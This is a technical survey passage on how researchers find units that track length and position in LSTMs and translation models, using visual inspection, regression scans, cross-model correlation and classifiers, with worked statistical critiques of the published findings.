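The evidence from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* *Hierarchical Structure*, is thinner. They trained GRUs with 15 units to solve spelled-out sums such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", and examined the best of 20. When they plotted how often each gate was saturated for sums of different lengths, the reset gate of one cell appeared to depend on the length. That is a remark about a gate's behaviour over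 whole expressions, and it does not show that any value rises token by token. It cannot single out length either. Every expression was fully bracketed, so one with $k$ numbers has $k-1$ operators and $k-1$ pairs of brackets, and its total length is

$$k + (k-1) + 2(k-1) = 4k - 3$$

A gate that depends on the number of brackets would therefore depend on length in exactly the same way.

In the activation plots, two of the 15 cells changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, and both looked equally meaningful. But the weights that turn the final state into an answer gave one of them, cell 12, hardly any direct influence on that answer.

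Both papers also describe the line-length cell in terms that don't quite fit it. Hupkes and colleagues mention cells that represent the length of the sentence, and Qian and colleagues mention selectivity for the length of the input sequence. The original cell reset at every newline, and newlines in a novel with 70-character lines often fall in the middle of a sentence. The three observations look alike but are different. One is of distance since a newline, one is of consumed length, and one is of a gate whose behaviour varies with the size of a sum. These are easy to confuse because a picture doesn't define the quantity it shows.

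### Searching with LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive tool that automates part of visual inspection. It plots each unit's value as the height of a line above the text, because people judge height more accurately than colour. The user selects a few words, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units that stay above the threshold for all of those words and, optionally, below it just before or after. It then searches the rest of the data for other passages in which many of the same units are on, and lists the 50 best matches. The user can display labels such as parts of speech next to the matches.

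The matches improve on a printed figure because they come from passages that the user did not choose. The threshold is poorly suited to counters, though, because the search does not use the slope of the activation. A unit that starts at zero and rises by 0.05 per word crosses a threshold of 0.6 at the twelfth word and stays "on" after that. Its matches would come from late in their sentences, which the user might notice if she displayed word numbers as labels.

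Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning in text and biological data, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. In a collection of pop and rock songs, they found single units that turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved. They attributed the difference to the more regular structure of the music. If they are right, the line-length cell may be so clear because of the file's layout, since a line break every 70 characters is one of the most regular features of *War and Peace*.

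They also point out that the tool cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis. When its matches suggested that a language model separates noun phrases from verb phrases, they checked this with a statistical analysis of all the annotated phrases.

### The case against looking, and the case for it

The main problem with visual inspection is that it produces no numbers. Karpathy and colleagues did not report how many cells they looked at, how many others had a slope, or how often the line-length cell failed to reset. They give 1.3 million parameters for their largest models, which implies roughly 700 cells in a three-layer LSTM. Their *War and Peace* test text of about 300,000 characters has more than 4,000 lines, but a figure has room for only a handful. A reader cannot tell whether the cell behaves this way on nearly all of those lines or on half of them.

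Hupkes and colleagues add that nobody can inspect cells by hand across many examples, and that visual inspection misses anything that several cells encode together. If ten cells each carried a noisy tenth of the count, all ten would look like noise. The researchers developed trained classifiers as an alternative.

How much hand-picking matters depends on the claim. One clear example on real text is enough to show that ordinary training can produce an LSTM that tracks something like line length, however many cells somebody had to look through to find it. Before 2015, one could reasonably argue that this would never happen, even if an LSTM might be able to track such things in principle. But no number of hand-picked pictures can support the claim that LSTMs generally keep track of length in one cell.

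Unlike scoring, visual inspection also works when the researcher does not know in advance what she is looking for. For example, a perfect line-length cell might fall evenly over each 70-character line and then reset. Over 40 lines, its correlation with the number of characters read so far is only about 0.025 in magnitude, because the count keeps climbing while the cell goes through the same range 40 times. A scan for units that track consumed length would rank this cell near the bottom. Someone has to see the colour start again at each newline before she can think to score every cell against the distance since the newline.

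## Regression scans: predicting length from each unit

A regression scan takes a pattern noticed in one cell, such as a value that falls along each line, and measures how well every unit predicts length. It covers all units over a whole test set, so it doesn't rely on hand-picked examples. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) used it in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* to find units that follow length in a translation model. Liu and colleagues later applied it to LSTMs that recall the middle word of a sequence.

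### The procedure

1. Run the trained network over a set of test sentences. After every token, store the value of every unit, together with the number of tokens read so far. A sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 observations.
2. For each unit separately, fit the straight line $\hat{y} = wx + b$ that best predicts the number of tokens $y$ from the unit's value $x$, in the least-squares sense.
3. Compute R² for each unit and rank the units by it.
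4. Search for a small set of units that predict length well together, using one weight per unit: $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k + b$.

The score compares the errors of the fitted line with the errors of someone who always guesses the average length $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

With a single unit, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation between the unit and length, so the unit's sign, scale and starting value do not affect it. A cell that falls by 0.4 per token scores as high as one that rises by 1.

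Here is a made-up example with one six-token sentence and three units.

| Tokens read | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | −1.4 | 4 |
| R² alone | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

For unit A, the best-fitting line is $\hat{y} = 0.81x + 0.65$, and its squared errors add up to 3.26. Guessing the average of 3.5 every time gives a total of 17.5, so R² is $1 - 3.26/17.5 = 0.81$. Unit B is unit A multiplied by −0.2, so it has the same R², and unit C has the lowest.

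The two top-ranked units are A and B, but their joint R² is still 0.81 because B only repeats A. A and C together predict the length perfectly, since $(2A + C)/3$ equals the number of tokens in every row. Where A is too high, C is too low by twice as much, so the errors cancel. The fourth step therefore has to score sets of units instead of taking the top of the ranking.

### What an R² means in tokens

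Even when R² is near 1, the precision of the prediction depends on how much the lengths vary. The typical (root-mean-square) error is the standard deviation of the lengths multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. If every test sentence has 30 tokens, the number of tokens read so far has a standard deviation of 8.7, and an R² of 0.894 corresponds to a typical error of 2.8 tokens. The same error would give an R² of 0.04 on ten-token sentences and 0.99 on hundred-token sentences. Testing a unit on longer text can therefore raise its R² a lot even if its predictions are no more accurate.

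Recent work on Transformers shows that a regression can have a high R² and still predict counts imprecisely. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked six open-weight models to count identical items and predicted the count from the models' internal states. R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.999, but the typical error ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items. At most of the layers they examined, the typical error was more than half an item, too large to recover the exact count reliably by rounding.

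An R² below 1 is also ambiguous. Suppose a unit rises by exactly 1 per token in one ten-token sentence and by exactly 1.5 per token in another. Its R² is 1 within each sentence, but the scan fits a single line to both and gives the unit 0.84. A noisy unit that rises at the same average rate in every sentence could get the same score. Plotting the unit's value against length, with one line per sentence, would distinguish the two cases.

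### A four-unit network that copies strings

Shi and colleagues wanted to know why neural translations come out at about the right length when nobody arranges for it. Statistical translation systems, the previous generation, favoured outputs that were too short. Their builders multiplied the score of a candidate by $c^{length}$ for some constant $c$, and then tuned $c$ to get good results. Those systems also crossed off source phrases as they translated them, which made it clear when a translation was complete. The neural model had neither device. In the slides for their talk, Shi and colleagues give its English–French output as 0.96 times the length of the human translations. Even a useless translation could be about as long as it should be: for "does he know about phone hacking?", the model wrote four placeholders for unknown words and a question mark. (Such models can nevertheless assign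 high probability to an empty translation, which Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, set out to explain.)

They started with a problem small enough to understand completely. They trained an LSTM encoder–decoder with four units to copy strings of a's and b's, using 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters. With only four units, they could plot the cell state for each string directly and didn't need a regression.

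Unit1 recorded the length as a negative number. It fell by about 1 each time the encoder read a letter, so a seven-letter string could leave it at −6.99. It then rose by about 1 each time the decoder wrote a letter. When it got back to zero, the probability of EOS rose sharply and the decoder stopped. In the "Roses fade" example, unit1 would track the negative of consumed length in the encoder and the negative of remaining length in the decoder. Because an LSTM cell can keep adding steps without limit, the steps did not have to shrink as the string got longer.

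The other units mostly stored the content of the string. Unit2 stored the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ended in a. Unit3 stored the number of a's at the start. Unit4 was harder to describe. It was positive for strings of only b's, with or without a final a, and otherwise its value correlated with both the length and the surplus of b's. So even in a network of four units, a scan for length would have found a second unit that partly predicted it.

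On new strings of up to 14 letters, the network sometimes confused an a with a b, but its output always had the right length. This fits the idea that the network handles length separately from content. On much longer strings, the length could be slightly off. For example, a string of 28 b's came out as 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this to steps that are not exactly 1.0.

The discrepancy can be small. Suppose each letter read lowers unit1 by $d$, each letter written raises it by $u$, and the decoder stops when unit1 is closest to zero. Then a 28-letter input produces 27 letters if $28d$ is between $26.5u$ and $27.5u$, and a 14-letter input produces 14 if $14d$ is more than $13.5u$. Both hold if $d$ is between 1.8% and 3.6% smaller than $u$. Weiss and colleagues found the same kind of fault in LSTMs trained on $a^nb^n$.

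A regression scan would not detect an error caused by a mismatch between the encoder's steps and the decoder's. R² ignores scale, so a unit that moves by 0.97 per letter still has an R² of exactly 1 with the number of letters read. Finding the error requires comparing the encoder's slope with the decoder's.

### A thousand units per layer

Shi and colleagues trained the full-scale model to translate English into French, using about 12 million sentence pairs. The model had two LSTM layers of 1,000 units each and no attention. They ran English test sentences through the encoder. After each word, they recorded the cell state and the number of words read so far, which gave 143,379 observations.

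A regression on all 1,000 units of a layer predicted length with an R² of 0.990 for the first layer and 0.981 for the second. No single unit counted nearly as cleanly as the copying network did. The best unit in the second layer, unit 109, had an R² of 0.894.

They chose sets of ten units in three ways. The simplest takes the ten units with the highest individual R². Greedy selection starts with the best single unit and repeatedly adds whichever remaining unit raises the joint R² most. Beam search does the same but keeps several promising sets at each size, because the best pair isn't always part of the best trio. All three methods avoid testing every possible set of ten, of which there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ for 1,000 units. Greedy selection needs only 9,955 regressions.

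| Units in the regression | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the highest individual R² | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Ten by greedy selection | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| Ten by beam search | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| All 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |

In the first layer, the ten units with the highest individual scores together leave 13.2% of the variance in length unexplained, while ten units chosen greedily leave 3.2%. The greedy set does better because, as in the made-up example, units with high individual scores can have the same errors, perhaps all rising too fast on the same sorts of words, so combining them adds little.

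Imagine ten units that each equal the true length plus some noise, with an individual R² of 0.8. If the noise in each unit is independent of the others, averaging the ten cancels most of it and the joint R² is 0.98. If all ten share the same noise, averaging cancels nothing and the joint R² stays at 0.8. In general, if every pair of noises has correlation $\rho$ and $n$ is the variance of one unit's noise divided by the variance of length, then $k$ such units reach

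$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + n\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)}$$

An individual R² of 0.8 means $n = 0.25$. With ten units and $\rho = 0.5$, the joint R² is 0.88, close to what Shi and colleagues found for the ten best first-layer units. They did not report the correlation between errors, so this calculation only illustrates how shared errors could produce a similar joint R².

The first layer as a whole predicts length slightly better, but the second layer concentrates more of its information about length in a few units. Adding a unit to a least-squares fit can never lower its R² on the data it was fitted to, so no first-layer unit can have an R² above 0.868 on its own, while unit 109 in the second layer does. The decoder uses the second layer's hidden state to choose the next word, but the regressions cover only the encoder and do not test whether the concentration serves that purpose.

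### How many units is enough?

Beam search in the second layer gives a picture of diminishing returns.

| Size of set | Units | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 109, 334 | 0.936 |
| 3 | 109, 334, 442 | 0.942 |
| 4 | 109, 334, 442, 53 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 109, 334, 442, 53, 46 | 0.951 |
| 6 | 109, 334, 442, 53, 46, 928 | 0.953 |
| 7 | 109, 334, 442, 53, 46, 433, 663 | 0.955 |

Adding unit 334 to unit 109 removes about 40% of the remaining error. After that the gains are small, and no set size is a clear stopping point. Four well-chosen units match the ten units that predict best individually, at 0.947. Ten units chosen by beam search leave 4.2% of the variance unexplained, and adding the other 990 reduces this to 1.9%, so much of the layer's information about length is in units that no list of "length units" would include.

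Unit 928 is in the best set of six that the search found but not in the best set of seven, where units 433 and 663 replace it. This can happen because beam search can build a set of seven from a set of six that was only second or third best. The search is a poor basis for calling unit 928 a length unit, since whether the unit helps depends on which others are already in the regression. The evidence is stronger for unit 109, which is in every set.

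The regression weights need similar care. A large weight on one unit in a regression with 1,000 inputs does not show that the unit is needed to predict length, because a different mixture of related units might do almost as well. In the made-up example, A and B contain identical information, so $0.81A$, $-4.07B$, and the average of the two predict length equally well.

### Scoring the fit on new sentences

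Shi and colleagues took their sentences from the translation test set, which the translation model had not trained on. They don't mention holding out any sentences to evaluate the regression itself, so the R² values appear to be measured on the same data used to fit the weights and choose the units.

This inflation of R² probably matters little with so much data. If 1,000 units contained only random noise, a regression on $N$ independent observations would still produce an average R² of $1000/(N-1)$, which is 0.007 for 143,379 observations. The true inflation is larger because words in the same sentence are not independent, but it could hardly account for a score of 0.98. It is smaller for a single unit, though picking the best of 1,000 adds a little.

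Dai and Fan had fewer distinct counts than coordinates in the state vector, and because the items were identical, little else varied. A regression with that many free weights can pass through every point, so they call R² on the fitted data vacuous. Instead, they held out every observation at certain counts, fitted the weights on the rest, and predicted the held-out counts. They also used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For a recurrent network that reads ordinary sentences, the minimum precaution would be to hold out whole sentences. Splitting by token would put neighbouring words, whose states are nearly the same, in both the fitted and held-out data.

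Testing the regression on unseen sentences guards against overfitting but not against drift, because a drifting cell correlates with the number of tokens as much on new text as on old.

### From the encoder to the end of the translation

The regressions predict how many words the encoder has read, but Shi and colleagues first asked about how many words the decoder writes. The two are connected because the decoder starts from the encoder's final state, so unit 109 in the decoder starts with the final value of unit 109 in the encoder.

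For the decoder, Shi and colleagues plotted one sample sentence. Units 109 and 334 both fell while the encoder read it and rose while the decoder wrote the translation, much like unit1 in the copying network. According to the slides, the model was ready to output EOS once both units were above zero. The two units behaved similarly but not identically, and Shi and colleagues describe them as features that each contribute to the decision to stop, rather than as a switch. A simple countdown to zero would not work, because the French sentence may need more or fewer words than the English one, depending on the wording the model generates.

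Although the units changed gradually, the probability of EOS jumped near the end from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ and then to 0.998. A steady count can produce such jumps because tanh is steep only near zero. With the output gate open, a cell that climbs from −3 to −2 raises the hidden state by 0.03, while a climb from −1 to 0 raises it by 0.76.

The full stop could also cause the same jump. Most sentences end in one, so a language model with no information about length would still learn that EOS is likely after it. The plot shows a single sentence with no intervention, so it cannot separate the effect of the count from the effect of the full stop. Comparing the probability of EOS after an early full stop and a late one would help, as would changing unit 109 directly.

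A readable count sometimes has little influence on a model's answer. When Dai and Fan shifted the predicted count inside their Transformers at the last token of the prompt, the answer stayed the same at nearly every layer they tried. Their models have a different design, and the result is not evidence about unit 109, but it shows that a count can be predicted with a high R² at a point where changing it has no effect.

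Networks can also count length when their task makes no use of it. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained LSTMs with eight units on strings that mix six kinds of brackets. At each step the network had to predict which brackets could come next. Opening brackets are always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever one of its kind is open, so the right answer depends on the six nesting depths and not on the length of the string. In one network, six of the eight units followed the six depths closely. In some cases, they also found units that counted input length. They saw this in plots and did not run a regression scan, but it is a reason not to assume that a network with a length unit needs it for its task.

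### Counting to the middle of 300 words

Liu and colleagues applied the scan to their middle-token task. A network can solve this task by counting up to the target, replacing the contents of its memory with that token, and keeping it until the end. They analysed the best of three LSTMs trained with different seeds, which had 100 units and was trained on English text cut into sequences of 300 words.

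The weights that turn words into vectors and vectors back into words were frozen, so the LSTM itself had to learn the task. The test sequences were drawn at random from the 100 rarest words. This also makes the scan cleaner than it would be with English sentences, because the words give no clue about position.

The whole cell state predicted the timestep with an R² of 0.998 on the test set. The best single units were neuron 77, at 0.919, and neuron 61, at 0.901. Liu and colleagues plotted both neurons for one random test sequence that the network got right. Both rose in a straight line up to the target token and then fell to nearly zero. The plot's axis goes up to 20, so it must show the cell state, because hidden-state coordinates cannot exceed 1.

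The plot and the scores do not fit together if the regression covered all 300 steps. Put the sequence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the unit be $x = t$ up to the midpoint and $x = 0$ afterwards. Then the average of $x$ is 1/8, and the averages of $x^2$ and $xt$ are both 1/24. This gives

$$\text{cov}(x,t) = \frac{1}{24} - \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = -\frac{1}{48}, \qquad \text{var}(x) = \frac{1}{24} - \frac{1}{64} = \frac{5}{192}, \qquad \text{var}(t) = \frac{1}{12}$$

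$$R^2 = \frac{(1/48)^2}{(5/192)(1/12)} = \frac{1}{5}$$

A perfect counter of this kind would score only 0.20 over the full sequence, and its slope would be negative because the long run of zeros comes at the late timesteps. The score of 0.919 must therefore refer to a shorter stretch, presumably up to the target or very near it. Liu and colleagues do not state the window in the paper, its appendix, or their conference poster.

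R² depends heavily on exactly where the window ends. The table shows the R² of a unit that rises by 1 at each of the first 150 steps and is zero afterward, for windows that start at the first step.

| Steps included after the drop | R² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.00 |
| 150 (the whole sequence) | 0.20 |

Including a single step after the drop in the regression window lowers a perfect counter's R² from 1.00 to 0.92, about the score of neuron 77. The published R² of 0.919 therefore has two possible explanations. Neuron 77 may be an almost perfect counter whose window ran one step too far, or the window may have ended before the drop and the neuron is imprecise. In the second case, its typical error over 150 steps would be about 12 steps, far too much for a network that has to pick out one particular token. The network would then also need information from other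 units. The whole state seems to provide it, with a typical error of about two steps over the same window.

In their paper, Liu and colleagues write that the LSTM counts with a subset of its neurons, but on their poster they write that LSTMs use individual neurons to count timesteps. The scan supports a weaker claim, that several individual neurons correlate strongly with the timestep. Liu and colleagues did not report how well neurons 77 and 61 predict the timestep together, so it is unclear whether neuron 61 adds anything or only duplicates neuron 77.

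Some networks may solve the task differently. In student seminar slides titled *'LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data' by Liu et al. (2018)*, Bernhard and Mayn describe a much smaller version of the task with a vocabulary of only nine digits. A network trained on equally frequent digits correctly named the middle digit in 82% of test sequences, but they saw no counting in its units. This is weak evidence because it comes from one informal run that they judged by eye, and they could have missed a count spread over several units.

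## Cross-model comparison and classifiers as ways to find position units

A regression scan can find only units that track a quantity the researcher chose in advance. Bau and colleagues instead ranked the units of a translation model by how closely each one matched some unit in other, separately trained translation models, and only then examined what the top units encode. They expected models that learn the same task to develop similar units for whatever matters most in it. The ranking used no position labels, yet many of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence. It also found units that researchers would be unlikely to look for, such as one that responds to numbers only at the start of a sentence.

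### Matching units between networks

The numbering of units in an LSTM is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged. Unit 464 in one network therefore has no special connection with unit 464 in another. The sign of a unit's activation is also arbitrary. A unit can rise through the sentence in one network while its counterpart falls in another, as long as the weights applied to it also change sign. A comparison has to check each unit against every unit of the other network, and it should ignore the sign of the correlation.

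The researcher runs all the networks over the same text and records every unit's value at every word. Let $x_i^m$ be the values of unit $i$ in network $m$, and let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation. Bau and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_{j} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

MaxCorr and MinCorr both start by finding the most correlated unit in each of the other networks. MaxCorr scores the original unit by the highest of these correlations, so one good match is enough for a high score. MinCorr uses the lowest, so a high score requires a good match in every other network.

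MinCorr and MaxCorr can differ widely for the same unit. For example, a unit that responds to verb tense in one of three English–Arabic models has best matches in the other two with correlations of 0.57 and 0.66, which are its MinCorr and MaxCorr when only those models are compared. Its strongest match in any model is a unit in an English–French model, with a correlation of −0.69. In three models that only copy English sentences, its best matches have correlations between 0.03 and 0.33 in absolute value. Over the full set of models, its MaxCorr therefore rises to 0.69 and its MinCorr drops to 0.03. Adding networks can never lower MaxCorr or raise MinCorr, so scores from studies with different numbers of networks are not comparable.

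Bau and colleagues also used two methods that allow for information spread over many units. One, regression ranking, uses linear regression to predict each unit's value from all the units of another network, and ranks the units with the smallest error highest. A unit ranks high if a linear combination of the other network's units matches it closely, even when no single unit does.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares directions, rather than single units, in both networks. It first reduces each network's state to the directions that account for 99% of its variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each network, that correlate most strongly, and repeats this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This produces a ranking of directions, each of which may mix all the units.

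### Variance explained by position

Bau and colleagues trained 18 two-layer LSTMs, with attention and 500 units per layer, on United Nations documents. The models translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, or copy it, with three models per target, each trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. The rankings cover the hidden state of the encoder's top layer, whereas Shi and colleagues had scanned the cell state, where a long count is easier to see.

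To find out what a top-ranked unit encodes, Bau and colleagues computed how much of its variance disappears once the position $p$ of the word is known:

$$1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(x \mid p)]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

This means putting all first words in one group, all second words in another, and so on. The numerator is the unit's average variance within these groups, and the denominator is its variance over all words. If the unit's value depends only on the word's position, the score is 100%. They computed a second score in the same way for token identity, with all occurrences of "the" in one group and all occurrences of "and" in another.

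Unlike the R² of a regression scan, this measure doesn't assume a straight line. The table compares the two measures for three made-up units, each of which behaves the same way in every nine-token sentence.

| Unit's values from first token to last | Variance explained by position | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.30 |

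Position fully determines the value of the unit that rises and then falls, but a straight-line fit gives it an R² of zero because the two halves cancel, so a scan by R² would discard it. For the unit that marks only the first word, position explains 100% of the variance, although the unit cannot distinguish the second word from the ninth. A high percentage shows that position predicts the unit's value, but that value may not be enough to identify the position.

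A unit's R² with position cannot exceed the share of its variance that position explains, because the unit's average value at each position predicts it at least as well as any straight line. The best unit found by Shi and colleagues has an R² of 0.894 with the number of words read, so it would score at least 89.4% on the measure used by Bau and colleagues. However, a unit that scores 92% on that measure could have a much lower R².

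The measure also does not separate position counted in tokens from relative position. Suppose half the sentences have 10 tokens and half have 30, and a unit's value is the exact fraction of the sentence completed. At the tenth token, its value is 1 in a short sentence and 0.33 in a long one. Still, grouping by the number of tokens read removes 74% of its variance, because the fraction and the count rise together within every sentence. A unit that scores 60% or 70% could therefore be a noisy counter or a precise record of relative position. A unit can record relative position precisely only if the encoder also reads from the end of the sentence, and Bau and colleagues do not specify the reading direction of their encoder.

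### What the top units encode

The printed rankings are for one English–Spanish model. Units 464 and 342 take the top two places in both the MaxCorr and MinCorr rankings, which differ considerably further down. Position explains 92% of the variance in unit 464 and 88% in unit 342, while token identity explains 10% and 7.9%, respectively.

| Ranking | Top 10: position explains over half the variance | Top 10: token identity explains over half | Top 20: labelled "Position" by Bau and colleagues |
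|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Regression ranking | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| SVCCA (directions) | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Most units on the MinCorr list are position units. Regression ranking and SVCCA mostly find units or directions that depend on the current word. For example, unit 260 responds to "and" and "or", and token identity explains 94% of its variance.

Bau and colleagues describe MaxCorr as also tending to rank position units highly, though less than MinCorr does. Their catalogue of the top 20 units gives little support for this, since it lists four position units for MaxCorr and seven for regression ranking. MaxCorr's other high-ranking units respond to features such as adjectives, plural nouns, parentheses and the boundaries of noun phrases. So the main difference in the data is between MinCorr and the other methods.

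Position and token identity can explain some of the same variance, so their percentages can add up to more than 100%. For unit 124, position explains 77% of the variance and token identity explains 48%, a total of 125%. The two overlap because some tokens tend to appear in particular positions. Full stops come at the end of a sentence, for example, and "The" often comes at the beginning.

Low percentages for token identity can also be partly an artefact. If a word occurs only once in the test text, its group has zero variance, which the method counts as fully explained. A unit of pure noise would therefore have an average score of $(K-1)/(N-1)$ for $K$ groups and $N$ independent observations. With 6,000 distinct words in a text of 100,000 words, that is 6%. No unit in the published lists has a token score below 6%, so unit 342's score of 7.9% may mean that it barely depends on the word. The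 problem is much smaller for position, because there are far fewer positions than distinct words, and many units in the lists have position scores below 1%.

The single position direction in the SVCCA list can't be read the same way as the single-digit counts above it, because each SVCCA direction must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A dozen units that rise together through the sentence can therefore contribute only one direction. Position explains 86% of the variance in the top direction, and the list is compatible with position being the most widely shared property. Position also explains between 18% and 30% of the variance in five of the other nine directions in the top ten, which suggests that the first direction does not capture everything that depends on position.

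### Is position simple enough for a few units?

Bau and colleagues attribute the difference between the rankings to the complexity of the encoded information. A token carries many kinds of linguistic information, including its part of speech and meaning, so an encoder spreads this information over many units. Position is fairly simple and fits into a few units. Because many top MinCorr units track position, the researchers infer that different models encode it similarly.

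The first part is plausible, because position is a single number and one coordinate can hold it. But "a small number" here is at least 13, since the catalogue labels 13 of the English–Spanish model's 500 units "Position". Position also explains 42% and 48% of the variance of two unlabeled units in the MinCorr list. The model would not need thirteen units if one were enough. They could be near-copies, noisy estimates that the decoder averages, or units that follow position in different ways, with some changing mostly at the start of a sentence and others later.

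A simple check would be to correlate the thirteen units with one another. The team's analysis toolkit has a function for this, documented in the Qatar Computing Research Institute's *neurox.interpretation*. The function clusters strongly correlated units, whether the correlation is positive or negative, and keeps one unit from each cluster. If all thirteen position units fell into a single cluster, that would fit the explanation well. Bau and colleagues did not report these correlations.

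The way MinCorr works may also favour position for a reason unrelated to how many units it needs. Take two units from different networks, let $v_x$ and $v_y$ be the shares of their variance that position explains, and suppose the remaining variance in one is unrelated to the remaining variance in the other. Their correlation is then

$$\rho(x, y) = \bar{\rho}\,\sqrt{v_x v_y}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation between the two curves that show each unit's average value at each position. Two units with 92% each and curves of the same shape correlate at 0.92. If one rises steadily and the other rises and then falls symmetrically, $\bar{\rho}$ is zero and so is their correlation, even if position determines both completely.

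A unit ranks high on MinCorr only if every other network has a unit with the same shape. Position units meet this condition easily, because an LSTM that accumulates something as it reads will usually produce a steady rise or a steady fall, and the direction does not affect the score. For token identity, there are thousands of possible shapes. A counterpart to unit 260 must respond to "and", "or", "well" and "addition", and not to other words. Another network could encode just as much about conjunctions but divide the words among its units differently. MinCorr would then score the unit low, while regression ranking, which can recombine the other network's units, would score it high, as the table shows.

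The choice of models may add to this effect. All 18 encoders take English input, so a word's position is the same whatever the target language, but the other information an encoder needs to encode about the word depends on that language. The tense unit, for example, had weaker counterparts in the English–Chinese models, at 0.18 to 0.51. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese does not mark tense on verbs.

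### A classifier for beginning, middle and end

Dalvi and colleagues, an overlapping team, combined the cross-model search with a supervised method. They trained a classifier to predict from the encoder's state whether a word is at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of its sentence, and then looked at which units had the largest weights. For a word with state $z_i$, the probability of label $l$ is

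$$P_\theta(l \mid z_i) = \frac{e^{\theta_l \cdot z_i}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i}}$$

so each label has its own list of weights $\theta_l$, one per unit. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The other two, which together form the elastic net, penalise large weights. The $\lambda_1$ term adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, which helps to single out individual units. The $\lambda_2$ term adds up their squares and spreads weight across similar units. If two units are identical, the $\lambda_1$ term is the same whether their weights are 1 and 0 or both 0.5, but the sum of squares drops from 1 to 0.5 when they share the weight equally. Dalvi and colleagues wanted this balance because they expected some properties to be represented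 by single units and others by groups.

If an encoder has a dozen similar position units, the classifier splits the weight among them, and all of them may rank below a less informative unit that has no duplicates. The ranking by weight also depends on scale, since a unit that varies over a tenth of another's range needs ten times the weight to have the same influence.

They set both $\lambda$ values to 0.00001 after a search on part-of-speech tagging, where this setting lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. They used the same values for the other tasks. The accuracies they report are for grammatical and semantic labels, so it is unclear how well the classifier predicted position.

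The top unit for position was number 1903. In the example sentence shown, it is strongly negative at the beginning, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. This pattern suits a three-way label very well, but predicting one of three labels requires little precision. A unit that changed only at the two boundaries between the parts would be more useful to the classifier than a perfect word counter, because the boundaries fall at different word counts in short and long sentences.

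Because the translation encoder was bidirectional, unit 1903 could also depend on the end of the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues describe the top 50 units as 2.5% of the total, which implies 2,000 units, or 500 for each direction in each of two layers. Their toolkit's documentation lists the units of bidirectional models by layer, with forward units before backward ones. If the 2018 experiments used the same order, unit 1903 belongs to the backward half of the second layer and processes the sentence from last word to first. It would then have its clear positive value at the point where it starts processing, and "position" could mean distance from the end of the sentence.

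Dalvi and colleagues write that several top units in the cross-model ranking correspond to a word's position in the sentence. But *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018), a short paper on the toolkit from the same team, cites that work for the finding that units handling sentence length and the end of the sentence are the most salient across translation models. In a bidirectional encoder, both descriptions could fit the same units.

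The classifier's top position units were also among the top units in the cross-model ranking, which compares three models per language pair with different starting weights and training sentences. Because the cross-model ranking does not use the labels, this overlap makes it unlikely that the classifier picked out unit 1903 through a quirk of its penalties. Dalvi and colleagues do not report how many position units the two lists share. Both lists also come from the same activations, so the overlap does not rule out drift.

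Their cross-model score resembles MaxCorr but, as printed, keeps the sign of the correlation. A unit that rises with position would then not score higher for having a mirror-image falling unit in another model. This matters less if each model has several position units, some rising and some falling, as may be true of the thirteen in the English–Spanish model.

### How much agreement between training runs proves

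A striking cell in a single network could be an accident of that training run. This is very unlikely for a unit with a high MinCorr, because it has a close counterpart in every other network in the comparison. Training reliably produces units that behave like it, at least in LSTMs of one size trained on one kind of text.

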